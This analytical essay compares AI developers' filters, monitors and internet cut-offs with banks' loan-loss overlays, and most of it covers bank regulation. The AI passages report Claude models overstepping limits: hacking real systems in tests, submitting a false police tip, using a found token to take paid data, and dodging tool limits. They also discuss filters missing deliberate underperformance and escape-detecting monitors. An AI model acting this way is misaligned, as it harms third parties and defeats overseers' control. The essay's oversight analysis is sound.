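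Measuring how well a deception filter works is also difficult, because a developer can calculate its catch rate only by counting the failures it missed. This is possible in tests of weapons filters because the testers know what they asked for and can compare each answer with a list of the details a harmful one would contain. When a deception filter misses something, usually nobody notices. A developer could truthfully report that its filter flagged 1,000 deceptive answers without knowing whether that was 95% of them or 5%. Researchers can address this by setting up tasks where they already know the truth, as Smyth and colleagues did when they planted defects, but only for the kinds of deception they think of.

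Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could adapt their method to misalignment by rewriting the constitution. This seems promising for behaviour that someone can describe in advance and spot in a text, such as a threat against a user, but much less so for a model that deliberately does slightly worse work.

Actions are often easier to judge than statements. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI monitors for misalignment whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools in its external products, even though this takes significant compute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This filter covers misalignment and has a fair chance of working, because an attempt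 to escape is usually visible in the commands. The alert is at least as important as the block, because if the system only blocked the attempts, the company would have fewer incidents and less reason to investigate them.

In practice, a single filter can cover both dangers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to Fable 5. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

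Anthropic had withheld cyber skills from the public largely because users might misuse them. But a filter that blocks hacking presumably blocks it whether the user asked for it or the model started it on its own. Someone who tested only the filtered product might never have seen the model's tendency to start hacking unprompted. So even if a misuse filter can stay in place permanently, the developer needs to know what the model does without it.

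### Filters and downloadable weights

These protections are not included when people download a model's weights. An output filter runs on the developer's servers, and a probe, which reads the numbers a model computes as it runs, has its own small set of parameters separate from the weights. A developer could publish a filter alongside the model, and anyone can already add an open one such as *HaloGuard 1.0*, but the person running the model decides whether to use it. Someone who wants to make a weapon will leave it off, and a company with harmless purposes may do the same because filters cost money and sometimes annoy customers. The original developer will not find out, because it no longer sees the model's answers.

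A filter protects only the copies of a model that the developer controls, so it doesn't help if the weights are stolen. This is one reason why Anthropic's precautions for Claude Opus 4 combined filters with stronger security against theft.

An output filter may well be the best available defence against the misuse of a closed model, but it is almost no defence once the weights are public, so any dependable protection for an open-weight model has to be in the weights. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, or try to make a trained model "unlearn" it. Sharma and colleagues see problems with both. Unlearning often fails to erase the knowledge completely, and filtering the training data is less flexible than a classifier that the developer can update when a new threat appears.

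Losing a filter that was blocking misaligned behaviour is worse in one respect, because ordinary use can then trigger that behaviour. A developer that relied on such a filter should at least tell people what the filter was catching before releasing the weights.

### Anthropic's internet cut-off

If a developer has no filter that catches the behaviour behind an incident, the quickest response is to remove the access that made it possible. In October 2026, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude models were taking unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal work.

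Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups Claude's unintended actions into four kinds: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits in its own web tool. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

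The sensitive form belonged to the Philadelphia police, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Claude's instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Like many lists of rules in prompts, this one failed on a case its author had not thought of.

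Within its scope, the internet cut-off was about as effective as a patch can be. A disconnected model cannot send a tip to the police, so no classifier has to judge whether the tip is false. But the evaluations can no longer measure how Claude behaves on the live web.

But the cut-off applied only to evaluations, not to other internal work or to customers' use of Claude. It would not have prevented one case that Bot Mutiny describes, in which an Anthropic researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project. The model found a token in a state agency's public dashboard and used it to get data from the agency's database that users normally have to pay for. Anthropic is dealing with such cases separately, by moving its internal agents to central infrastructure with stronger containment.

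Anthropic took much longer to detect the false tip than to disclose it. No filter stopped Claude from submitting the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered the submission 72 days later, on 28 September. It notified the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ) and published its report on 9 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they had not known about the tip either, because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

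Anthropic also briefed the White House and notified the government agencies involved, but did not name the affected organisations publicly, partly at their request. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure and said it underlined the need for independent verification. That is reasonable, because the public knows only about the cases that Anthropic found and decided to report.

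Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. The police tip seems to be an exception, as Claude was apparently just producing example content. "Persistence" usefully describes what the cases have in common, but it does not explain how the habit got into the model. OpenAI could trace its goblins to a particular reward. Perhaps Claude's training rewarded finished tasks without penalizing the workarounds, but this would need checking, and Anthropic says its view may change with further analysis.

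The company had gone further in investigating some earlier, more serious incidents. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner for leaving the test environment connected to the internet. To check whether the models had simply mistaken real targets for simulated ones, Anthropic edited a transcript from one of its cybersecurity incidents to make it clearer that the situation was real. Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely.

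In its September assessment of these incidents, Anthropic called Claude's actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models had kept to the exercises they were given, sometimes tried to stop and never tried to hide what they did. Anthropic thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases don't entirely fit that expectation. Anthropic rates them as much less severe, but a statistics project is ordinary use, and Claude still took a token to access data it was supposed to pay for.

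Anthropic said that it would keep the internet off until it had confirmed that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". In other words, it will lift one patch when another patch works, whether or not the model has changed. A new tool blocked all the described cases in testing, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result says little about the next one. (Sharma and colleagues tested their filters on kinds of attack that they had kept out of the training data, which is a harder test.)

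Fortune reported that Anthropic is also modifying Claude's training to make further misbehaviour less likely. Anthropic admits that alignment training alone is not yet sufficient. This looks much more like managing a known defect than hiding one. The danger is that monitoring could become good enough to restore internet access before anyone has established where the persistence comes from, making the investigation seem less urgent.

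## Why banks' overlays lasted

Banks introduced many of their overlays as emergency measures during the Covid-19 pandemic, when their models stopped giving believable results. Overlays first appeared at large European banks in 2020, according to *Financial reporting of European banks* (2026), a study of annual reports by the audit firm Forvis Mazars. Of the 26 banking groups in the study, 25 still had them at the end of 2025. Some banks had neglected their models for those five years, but there were also better reasons for keeping an overlay.

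### What the models could not represent

A loan-loss model uses records of past lending to estimate how defaults change with conditions such as unemployment and gross domestic product (GDP), then applies that relationship to economic forecasts. In mid-2020 the forecasts were very poor, so the models predicted many defaults. But governments were supporting wages and businesses, and banks expected many borrowers who would have defaulted in an ordinary recession to keep paying, so they adjusted the modelled losses downwards.

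A year later, the economic outlook had improved, and borrowers' recent records looked unusually good because government support had kept arrears down. The models now predicted implausibly low losses, so banks raised the estimates, and no fixed correction would have worked in both years.

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, writes to their chief financial officers every year about auditors' findings. In *Thematic feedback from the 2020/2021 round of written auditor reporting*, Saporta (2021) attributed the models' poor performance partly to the scale of government support. Another cause was that many of the models could not distinguish vulnerable sectors from the rest.

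The pandemic was the first of these problems. In November 2022 the ECB asked 51 banks how they provided for five newer risks: energy supply, supply chains, the environment, inflation and geopolitics. It later added high interest rates. None of the six had the long history of losses that a statistical model needs.

Some banks replied that their models would pick up these risks through GDP. The ECB rejects this, because a trade war can bankrupt exporters even if GDP does not fall. Suppose that one borrower in ten is an exporter and that every borrower has a 1% chance of default. A trade war raises the exporters' chance to 11% and leaves GDP roughly unchanged. The average chance of default is now 2%, but a model based only on GDP still gives 1%, so the bank provides for half the losses it should expect. Even so, between 12% and 21% of the banks, depending on the risk, relied mainly on this method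 at the end of 2023, and the number was growing.

A household with a fixed-rate mortgage does not feel a rise in interest rates until the fixed term ends, so any resulting default may come years later. *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 ECL and climate risk* (Bailey, 2024), another of the PRA's letters, noted that models generally did not fully capture these delayed defaults.

### Adjusting an input, a parameter or the total

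In the earlier example, a bank had £10 million of loans, its model estimated a loss of £75,000, and the managers added £25,000 for a jump in energy prices. They could instead have reached the same £100,000 total by changing an input, giving the model a gloomier economic forecast so that every borrower's probability of default rose from 1.5% to 2%. Or they could have changed a parameter. If £2 million of the loans were to energy-intensive firms, raising the default probability of those firms alone from 1.5% to 4% would also have added £25,000.

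| What the bank changes | Provision | Default probability, energy-intensive firms | Default probability, other borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £75,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| An input (the economic forecast) | £100,000 | 2% | 2% |
| A parameter (default probability of energy-intensive firms) | £100,000 | 4% | 1.5% |
| The final total | £100,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

All three adjustments give the same provision, but only the change to the parameter shows which loans have become riskier, and this can affect the provision later. An increase from 1.5% to 4% may well be enough to move the loans to Stage 2. If their lifetime losses are three times the 12-month losses, the provision for the energy-intensive firms rises from £40,000 to £120,000, and the total to £180,000. If the managers instead add £25,000 to the total, the records still show every firm at 1.5%, so no loan moves to Stage 2.

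The ECB strongly recommends that banks stop adjusting only the total. It sees a contradiction in treating a risk as large enough to provide for but too small to affect any loan's stage. If a bank can't identify the individual borrowers, it can still move a whole group of loans to another stage, as in the coal miners' mortgage example.

The precision of overlays also varies among UK banks. Saporta (2023), in *Thematic feedback from the 2022/2023 round of written auditor reporting*, described some banks that lowered the internal credit score of every customer in a sector by one notch. Others were much more precise and recalculated the default probability of individual loans, assuming the borrowers had less disposable income.

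### How large the overlays were

On average, overlays reduced UK banks' modelled losses by about 9% in June 2020 and increased them by about 21% in June 2021. In 2020, banks facing the same pandemic adjusted in different directions, from a cut of more than 30% to an increase of 73%. By 2021 all of them were adding to their modelled losses, by between 7% and 78%. The spread shows how little the models had in common, though it doesn't prove that any bank was wrong, because banks have different borrowers and different models.

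At the euro-area banks in the ECB's review, overlays made up about a quarter of provisions on performing loans, with no visible downward trend by the end of 2023. The UK share was lower, at about 17%, even though the PRA also counts changes to inputs and parameters as overlays. The PRA's own figure is 21% because it measures overlays against the model's result rather than the final provision.

More recent figures from Forvis Mazars do show a decline. Overlays averaged 14% of loan-loss provisions at the end of 2020 and 16% a year later, then fell each year, to 14%, 12%, 10% and 9% at the end of 2025. These percentages are not comparable with the ECB's figure of a quarter, because they include provisions on loans already in default and cover banks outside the euro area, such as those in the UK.

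Total provisions also shrank over this period, from an average of 1.83% of loans in 2020 to 1.20% in 2025. Multiplying each year's figure by overlays' average share of provisions suggests that overlays fell by roughly more than half, from about 0.26% of loans to about 0.11%. Banks still differ widely: in 2025, one bank's overlays made up 39% of its provisions, while another's reduced its provisions by 3%.

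Some banks have cut their overlays less. *Novel Challenges from Novel Risks* (2026), a white paper by the consultancy d-fine, reports that some euro-area banks still have adjustments at 50% to 60% of their pandemic peak.

The consultancy Zanders found no common direction in Dutch banks' overlays in 2025. ABN AMRO and ING reduced theirs, while Rabobank, ASN Bank and NIBC increased theirs. Rabobank's overlay for geopolitical risk alone rose from €76 million to €128 million. ABN AMRO and ING account for geopolitics by adjusting an input to their models, the pessimistic economic scenarios. Their smaller overlays therefore don't show that their models have learned more about geopolitical risk than Rabobank's.

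### Why banks kept them

A model can learn what a risk does to borrowers only after some of them have defaulted because of it. Defaults were rare for several years after the pandemic, so banks' modellers had little data to work with. In 2023 the PRA still described finding data for new models as a "pervasive issue". The ECB expects the shortage to last for the foreseeable future, and thinks that even in the long run banks will need simulations and scenario analysis alongside their older models.

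New risks also arrived before banks had dealt with the old ones. After the pandemic, banks faced problems with energy supply and inflation, and then high interest rates. According to Forvis Mazars, the largest overlays in 2025 reflected economic uncertainty, particularly over US tariffs, and pending changes to the models. Banks also began to provide for risks they had ignored. The share of banks in the ECB's review that provided for climate and environmental risks rose from 16% to 55% within a year. A bank's overlay total could therefore have stayed the same even if the bank had replaced every overlay it had in 2020. Anthropic's system prompts changed in a similar way, as Anthropic added new corrections and removed old ones.

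Some banks had data but did not trust it. If they had recalibrated their models on figures from 2020 and 2021, the models would have linked severe recessions to few defaults. If the next recession came without such generous support, they would have predicted far too few losses. Saporta reported that some banks postponed recalibration to prevent this. But the delay created a backlog, and models built on data several years old stayed in use. In these cases, an overlay on an old model was probably better than a new model fitted to misleading data.

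This was a sound reason to wait, but banks still needed a plan. Banks had faced a similar problem in earlier crises, when lenders' leniency towards struggling borrowers distorted the records. The PRA nevertheless saw little evidence that banks had a clear way of choosing which years of data to use.

Overlays also lasted because they took up the time of staff who could have fixed the underlying models. Modelling staff were scarce, and in 2020 some banks delayed independent reviews of their models so that staff could concentrate on calculating overlays. Of all the reasons overlays lasted, this one best supports the view that patches delay repairs, because work on the patches slowed the repairs even if nobody wanted to hide a bad model.

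The PRA also saw little root-cause analysis. Without it, a bank could not tell whether its model's errors came from a temporary distortion in the data or a lasting weakness in the model. The bank could remove an overlay for a temporary distortion once the data returned to normal, but removing one that corrected a lasting weakness would leave its provision too small. A bank that did not know which problem it had was therefore likely to keep the overlay.

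Supervisors encouraged this caution. The PRA wanted banks to have a framework to stop them releasing pandemic overlays before dealing with the underlying problems. In later letters it repeatedly asked them to check whether they had missed a risk that needed an overlay. The ECB acknowledges that its own demands for adequate provisions may explain why overlays remained so prominent.

The pressure has not eased since. d-fine's *Novel Challenges from "Novel Risks"*, which introduces the white paper, notes that the ECB has made novel risks a supervisory priority for 2026 to 2028. All the banks it supervises directly must address these risks in their provisions. A bank without enough data for a model will usually do so with an overlay, so some of the apparent slow progress on models comes from banks complying with the supervisor.

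### Temporary solution or best available method

The two supervisors seem to disagree about how long banks should keep using overlays. In 2021 the PRA called them "only a temporary solution" and told banks to give due priority to reducing their reliance on them. When a bank lacks the data to model a new risk, the ECB prefers an overlay to forcing the risk into the model. It considers ignoring the risk worst of all, since that systematically underestimates losses.

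The ECB objects to forcing a risk into a model because it "sacrifices model quality". A model fitted to very few cases may reflect coincidences rather than real patterns. Suppose a bank has seen only three firms default because of energy prices, and two were bakeries. A model revised to include energy prices might rate bakeries as risky even when energy is cheap. An overlay lets the bank keep the part of the model that works and allow for energy prices separately.

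This is a good argument for overlays on new risks. It does not justify leaving a known, repairable fault in place, and the ECB does not claim that it does. The PRA was largely concerned with models that had such faults, like the failure to distinguish between sectors, and it also called the use of overlays crucial in the same 2021 letter. The two views are mostly compatible because they apply to different defects.

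Experience has also brought the PRA and the ECB closer. The PRA wrote in a 2022 letter that model performance "has continued to be impaired", according to MLex's *UK financial firms and auditors told to improve accounting models, climate risks* (2022). In 2023 it reported that some banks had rebuilt their models and removed overlays after fixing their root causes, while others were still using old models that they themselves rated as underperforming. By 2024, Bailey expected reliance on overlays to persist for the foreseeable future, which is very close to the ECB's position.

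*Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)* (Bailey, 2025) reported that overlays for borrowers who might struggle with higher payments or have trouble refinancing had generally fallen, partly because the shock to incomes had already reached a large share of retail borrowers. Once this has happened, a bank can see which customers are in difficulty instead of guessing, so it can shrink the overlay even if its model has not improved.

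Banks were also repairing the models themselves. More of them were building interest rates into their new retail models, which makes the models more sensitive to whether borrowers can afford their payments. But most of the work was unfinished. Banks were at different stages of multi-year plans and had generally made less progress on models for corporate loans, so they continued to use overlays for risks in particular sectors.

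A rebuilt model is also hard to check at first, because the bank must wait for enough loans to go bad to see whether the new predictions are right. Bailey expected gaps in monitoring for this reason. A bank that removes an overlay on the day it installs a new model then relies on a model that has had little testing in real conditions.

### What an old overlay proves

A bank that has used overlays for five years has gone five years without a model whose results it would accept unadjusted. The overlays' age alone does not show whether the bank could have had such a model, or whether anyone was hiding a bad one.

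Suppose two banks each add £25,000 to a modelled loss of £75,000 every year for five years. One makes the same correction to the same loans each time, while the other adds the money for a different reason each year, starting with the pandemic and ending with tariffs. Their accounts could show identical totals, but the first bank's additions are much harder to justify. If the correction has proved right five times, the bank has five years of evidence about what its model gets wrong and could probably build the correction into the model. If nobody has checked whether it was right, that is a different and arguably worse failure.

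An overlay that changes in size and direction is easier to defend, because it probably responds to events the model could not have anticipated. But a series of overlays that seem unrelated may have a common cause. A model that treats all companies alike will need one correction for energy prices, another for tariffs and another for the next shock. Each overlay would look new and temporary, even though they all correct for the same weakness.

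Like the drop in goblins after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, the disappearance of an overlay does not prove much either. The bank may have repaired the model, but the risk may also have passed, or the bank may have moved the adjustment into its economic scenarios.

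## What supervisors and auditors found behind the overlays

The ECB questioned the same 51 banks, almost half of those it supervises directly, about their provisions in November 2022 and again a year later. Between the two rounds, it told individual banks what to improve. By combining the answers with the figures that banks regularly report to it, the ECB obtained separate numbers for the overlay and the model's own result, which readers of a bank's accounts often lack.

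### Larger profits, larger overlays

The ECB used these numbers to check whether a bank's provisions depended on how much it earned. It compared each bank's profit before provisions with the provisions from its overlays, and separately with those from its models, all as a share of its performing loans at the end of 2023. Banks with higher profits had larger overlays, a statistically significant relationship. Provisions from the models were not correlated with profit.

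A bank's profit should have little bearing on how much its borrowers will fail to repay. One reason for a connection between profits and overlays is earnings management, the choice of accounting estimates to make reported profits look better or steadier. An increase in provisions counts as a cost, so adding an overlay lowers profit that year, and removing it raises profit in a later year. Suppose a bank earns £150,000 before provisions in one year and £100,000 in the next, while its borrowers and its model's estimate of losses stay the same. If managers add a £25,000 overlay in the first year and remove it in the second, the bank reports a profit of £125,000 both times, and its business looks steady to investors.

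The ECB concluded that banks had used overlays to manage earnings, but it compared different banks at a single date, which leaves other possible explanations. For example, a bank with risky customers charges them more interest, so it could have both higher profits before provisions and higher expected losses. But its model should then also produce higher provisions, and the ECB found no such pattern.

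A narrower version of this explanation, based on interest rates, is harder to dismiss. In 2023, high rates would have increased the income of banks with many variable-rate loans and also made those loans harder to repay. The ECB lists models that did not use interest rates among the reasons for overlays on commercial property. A bank with many variable-rate loans and such a model would have had high profits, a large overlay and an unchanged model result without any manipulation.

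Managers of a profitable bank may also add larger overlays because they feel able to be cautious. Depositors would mind this less than hidden losses, but IFRS 9 requires an unbiased estimate of losses, so profit should neither raise nor lower it. This explanation would also mean that the least profitable banks, which have the least income to absorb losses, were adding the smallest overlays.

The slope is significant for overlays and there is no correlation for models, but this does not prove that the two slopes differ. Some of the gap could be chance in a sample of 51. Smoothing also happens over several years, so figures for one date cannot show whether any bank added to its overlay in a good year and released it in a bad one.

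Still, ECB research published in 2020 had already found that total provisions rose with profits. The later review traced this link to the part of the provision that managers set by hand, where one would expect to find earnings management. Earnings management is probably part of the explanation, but the ECB would have to follow the same banks for several years to establish how large a part. d-fine fairly warns that the overlays still on some banks' books offer "substantial leeway for earnings management", but this is not evidence that any bank has used that leeway.

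Managers can also influence what goes into a model. In *Limitations of Implementing an Expected Credit Loss Model*, Bischof, Haselmann and colleagues (2022) compared how German banks preparing for IFRS 9 and German banks staying on national accounting rules rated the same borrowers. Under IFRS 9, a loan can stay in Stage 1 if the bank rates the borrower as investment grade. If the bank downgrades the borrower below that level, the loan moves to Stage 2 and the provision rises sharply.

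The banks preparing for IFRS 9 gave the same borrowers better ratings than the other banks did. The gap was widest around the cut-off, where a downgrade costs most. Relative to the other banks, they became about 7 percentage points less likely to classify a loan to the same borrower as Stage 2. Bischof and colleagues estimate that this removed about 24% of the new rules' intended effect.

This is stronger evidence than the ECB's correlation, because differences between borrowers cannot explain it. Honest disagreements about credit risk would also be unlikely to cluster at one accounting threshold. (The same banks also reduced their real risk, by ending more of their relationships with the borrowers most likely to fall into Stage 2.) So if supervisors banned overlays, some of the judgement in provisions would probably move into the ratings, where it is harder to find.

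An AI developer could face a similar temptation with an output filter. If customers complained about refusals shortly before a launch, for example, the developer might raise the threshold for blocking an answer. Someone who knew only the threshold could not tell whether the developer chose it for commercial reasons or from an honest estimate of the risk.

### Corrections that never reached the loans

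A bank can set aside the right amount of money for a risk and still classify the risky loans as safe. The bank in the earlier example would do this if it covered the risk from its energy-intensive firms by adding £25,000 to its total provision.

The alternative was to raise those firms' default probability and move their loans to Stage 2:

| | Overlay on the total | Firms moved to Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
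| Total provision | £100,000 | £180,000 |
| Loans in Stage 2 | none | £2 million |
| Share of loans in Stage 2 | 0% | 20% |

Moving the firms to Stage 2 raises their own provision eightfold, from £15,000 to £120,000, which is about the average increase that Bischof and colleagues report.

The classification also matters to people outside the bank. According to the IASB's *Post-implementation Review IFRS 9 Financial Instruments—Impairment* (2024), people who use banks' accounts take a significant increase in credit risk as a sign that an economic loss has occurred. In the example, they would see no such increase. If the managers removed the £25,000 a year later, the individual loan records would not show that anyone had ever doubted those firms.

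Banks' overlays often left the staging of loans unchanged. In the ECB's first round, 43% of banks reported that their overlays and in-model adjustments affected staging at least partly. A year later, after the ECB had sent banks its recommendations, the share was 49%. Only 38% planned to assess whole groups of loans for Stage 2 in the second round, up from 29%. Over the same year, the share of banks providing for climate and environmental risks more than tripled. Banks were evidently much quicker to add provisions for new risks than to change how they classified their loans in response.

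At the end of 2023, the banks that did not connect their adjustments to staging had lower provisions relative to their loans, fewer loans in Stage 2 and fewer transfers into it. The Stage 2 figures are to be expected, because an overlay that does not affect staging cannot move a loan to another stage. The lower provisions are more informative, because a bank could have compensated with a larger overlay. Some of these banks may have had safer borrowers, but the ECB believes that poor methods lead to low provisions. A lender can lose most of a loan but never gets back more than it is owed, so information that a bank has not yet used tends to raise its estimate of losses. The ECB concludes that there are "natural incentives for banks not to improve their accounting quality".

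Two ECB officials, McCaul and Walter (2023), had reported similar results from the first round in *Overlays and in-model adjustments*. They compared 31 banks that adjusted only the total with eight that adjusted the probability of default. The 31 had significantly lower provisions relative to their performing loans, though eight banks is a small comparison group.

McCaul and Walter also found that, among the 31 banks, those with the largest share of overlays in their provisions had the lowest provisions overall. Some of this correlation is arithmetic. Suppose two banks each have an overlay worth 0.1% of their loans, and one bank's model adds another 0.1% while the other's adds 0.4%. Overlays make up 50% of the first bank's provisions and 20% of the second's, and the first bank also has the lower total, 0.2% of loans against 0.5%. The correlation appears here even though the overlays are the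 same size, so it can't show whether overlays displaced other provisions.

There is also evidence that overlays add to provisions. The European Banking Authority's *IFRS 9 Implementation by EU Institutions* (2023), a study of 37 banks by the EU agency that writes common banking rules, compared banks that used overlays for more than half of their portfolios with those that used them for fewer. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, average provisions on Stage 2 loans rose from 3.18% to 4.10% of those loans at the heavier users and fell from 3.49% to 3.38% at the others.

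These findings are compatible with the ECB's. The European Banking Authority measured how much banks had set aside for loans already in Stage 2, while the ECB is concerned about loans that should have been in Stage 2 but weren't. An overlay on total provisions can increase the amount set aside for Stage 2 loans without moving the missing loans into Stage 2.

An AI developer can make the same mistake as the bank with the energy firms. Suppose a coding model often claims to have done work it has not done, and the developer adds a filter that catches most of these claims. If the developer still lists the model as suitable for unsupervised work, the filter has improved the answers, but the developer has not considered the known defect when deciding where to use the model. Another team choosing a model from that list would have no reason to be careful.

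### Who checked the overlays

The ECB also examined who decided on overlays and who reviewed them. About a third of the banks lacked a sound process for handling the relevant information and relied too heavily on purely subjective judgement. Others used single amounts to cover a wide range of risks, which the ECB calls umbrella overlays. If a bank holds £25,000 for energy prices, inflation and war together, nobody can tell how much to remove when energy prices fall.

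Some banks had more basic gaps in responsibility. Although 65% of the banks had a process for identifying new risks often enough and deciding on overlays for them, 44% did not describe clearly who did what and reported that their finance and business departments had little or no involvement. At these banks the risk department took the lead, with few checks on its work. The ECB thinks accountants should have a larger role because they have long experience of providing for risks that statistics cannot capture. Governance had improved since the first round, but the ECB still rated only 30 banks satisfactory.

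The overlays may have been right despite these findings, since a well-informed risk officer working alone might choose a better figure than a committee. But the bank would have trouble explaining the figure after that person left, and if profit had influenced it, nobody else would have been in a good position to notice.

The UK evidence comes from reports to the PRA by the banks' own auditors, summarised in Saporta's 2021 letter. The letter names no banks and often omits how many had a given problem, so it is better evidence of the kinds of failure than of how common they were. Besides the shortage of root-cause analysis and the delayed model reviews, the auditors described overlays that had not gone through the controls banks normally apply to their models.

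When a bank builds a loss model, staff who did not build it are supposed to validate it. During the pandemic, banks no longer trusted their loss models and corrected them with overlays that had been checked less than the models. They calculated these overlays from large amounts of improvised data and from new models that were outside the validation process, some with only hastily adapted controls. The PRA noted that banks' testing did not cover all the new models and critical data behind even their material pandemic overlays.

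The ordinary controls had not worked well either. Banks monitor their models partly by back-testing, comparing predicted losses with actual ones. Back-testing always lags behind events, and much of the data came from good economic times, so monitoring did not reveal how badly the models were doing in 2020. Managers increasingly relied on their own judgement of whether results were plausible. Only one bank had analysed which of its models were most likely to have passed their "breaking point", by comparing the current economic scenarios with the conditions for which it had calibrated each model.

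Banks had good reason to improvise in the spring of 2020, because leaving the models' results unadjusted would have been worse. The more serious criticism is that the most significant gaps in model controls were similar to those the PRA had found the year before. AI developers also write some of their patches in a hurry. xAI's promise to review future edits to Grok's system prompt implies that an edit could previously reach users with less checking than a change to the model would presumably have had.

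A bank could make up for a hurried overlay by checking later whether it was right. Suppose its model predicts losses of £75,000 and the managers add £25,000. If similar cases keep producing losses near £100,000, the managers understand something that is missing from the model. If losses stay near £75,000, the overlay was probably unnecessary. One year's results are weak evidence, because an overlay for a trade war can be reasonable even if the trade war never happens, but over many overlays and several years the bank would learn whether its judgement was good.

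The European Banking Authority found that banks had often not back-tested their overlays against later losses, and that the vast majority had no plans to start soon. It acknowledged that this was probably because banks regard overlays as temporary and because much of the calculation is expert judgement, but it did not accept these reasons for adjustments that have become a permanent part of provisioning. The lack of back-testing also makes it harder for supervisors to tell whether profitable banks managed their earnings by systematically adding too much.

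Even when banks back-tested their models, they often took no concrete action on the results. This is some of the clearest evidence for the view that patches delay repairs, since these banks had the means to find the fault. But the European Banking Authority did not separate banks with large overlays from the rest in this finding, so the inaction may have had other causes, such as a shortage of staff.

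### What outsiders could see

Investors can allow for a poor overlay if the bank tells them enough about it. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the enforcement of accounting standards in the EU, checked how much 44 banks in 21 countries disclosed in their accounts for 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Its report, *On the application of the IFRS 7 and IFRS 9 requirements* (2021), found that 80% of the banks, or about 35, had adjusted their provisions after running the model.

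About 71% of those 35 banks stated how much the adjustments had changed their provisions, and 60% gave specific reasons and methods. Large banks did better than small ones on both counts. Some of the others said little more than that management had used its judgement and its knowledge of the loans. Readers of such accounts cannot tell whether the overlay reflects a new risk or compensates for a broken model.

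Only three banks disclosed how their adjustments had affected the movement of loans between stages, so a reader could almost never tell whether a bank had moved its risky loans or had only added money to the total. Only a few banks described who approved the adjustments or whether anyone had validated them independently.

Adjustments made inside the model were even less visible. Of the 44 banks, 77% had made some, but very few disclosed the amounts, which ESMA accepts are often difficult to calculate. The changes to default probabilities that the ECB prefers are also much harder to track than an overlay on the total, so a bank that follows the ECB's advice may end up with better provisions but accounts that are harder to interpret.

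The 2020 accounts may be an unfair sample, since banks wrote them in a crisis and had little practice explaining overlays. But complaints continued. In *IASB's Request for Information on the Post Implementation Review of IFRS 9* (2023), a letter to the IASB, ESMA described banks' methods for calculating and releasing overlays as "very heterogeneous". Some banks still relied on expert judgement with little evidence behind it. Damyanova and Lozano (2025), writing for the financial data company S&P Global, reported that differences in managers' judgement made banks' health difficult to compare. Overlays for American tariffs were distorting the figures much as pandemic overlays had.

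ESMA wanted each bank to disclose the amount of every material overlay, the reason for it, the method and the effect on staging. AI developers' disclosures can leave out similar details. OpenAI explained the goblin instruction but didn't report how often it worked, much as a bank might explain an overlay without stating the amount.

### The reply from the IASB

The IASB reviewed the loan-loss rules between 2022 and 2024 and reached a much more favourable verdict: the rules were "working as intended" and had no fatal flaws. It held dozens of meetings with banks, investors, auditors and regulators, received 79 comment letters and examined academic research. Almost everyone it consulted agreed that banks now recognised losses earlier than under the old standard, and many said overlays helped.

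The people consulted also complained that banks' use of overlays varied, including in how they repurposed existing ones, and that banks generally gave too little information about why they had made an adjustment and how they had chosen its size. The IASB decided to keep the rules on measuring losses unchanged, but to start a medium-priority project to improve disclosure of credit risk, including managers' adjustments.

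It left the measurement rules alone because the existing principles apply whatever method a bank uses. If the standard listed acceptable methods, banks might abandon good ones that were not on the list, or treat the listed ones as approved in all circumstances. This is a sensible concern, especially for overlays, which are most useful when something happens that nobody planned for.

The IASB's favourable verdict and the ECB's findings are more compatible than they first appear, because the IASB asked whether the standard was clear and suitable, while the ECB asked whether banks were following it. A good standard that many banks apply badly would produce both sets of findings. The ECB says that a bank that provides for a risk but ignores it in staging is breaking IFRS 9 as written.

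They disagree more on whether a rule that leaves so much to judgement can be enforced. ESMA asked the IASB to state in the standard that overlays must be consistent with objective and verifiable evidence, but the IASB made no such change. Bischof and colleagues go further, arguing that a cruder rule can work better than a precise one if the precise rule depends on internal estimates that outsiders can hardly verify. The academic research the IASB reviewed contains some support for this concern, including evidence that the judgement used in applying IFRS 9 has increased earnings management.

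ESMA agrees that banks now make provisions sooner, but its letter cites an ECB analysis of loans from 1,721 European banks, which found that most provisioning for the average loan still happens at or after default.

On balance, the IASB has a good case for allowing overlays but a weaker one for relying mainly on disclosure to improve them. If a bank knows why it added £25,000, disclosure lets investors judge the decision. But many banks had not compared their overlays with later losses, so they had no such results to disclose.

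## How a patch affects what tests can show

A developer that tests only its finished product learns how often the product fails, but not how often the model would fail without the patch. It is much like a bank that never compares its overlays with later losses.

### Two products with the same failure rate

A simple formula connects what users see with what the model would do on its own:

visible failure rate = underlying failure rate × (1 − catch rate)

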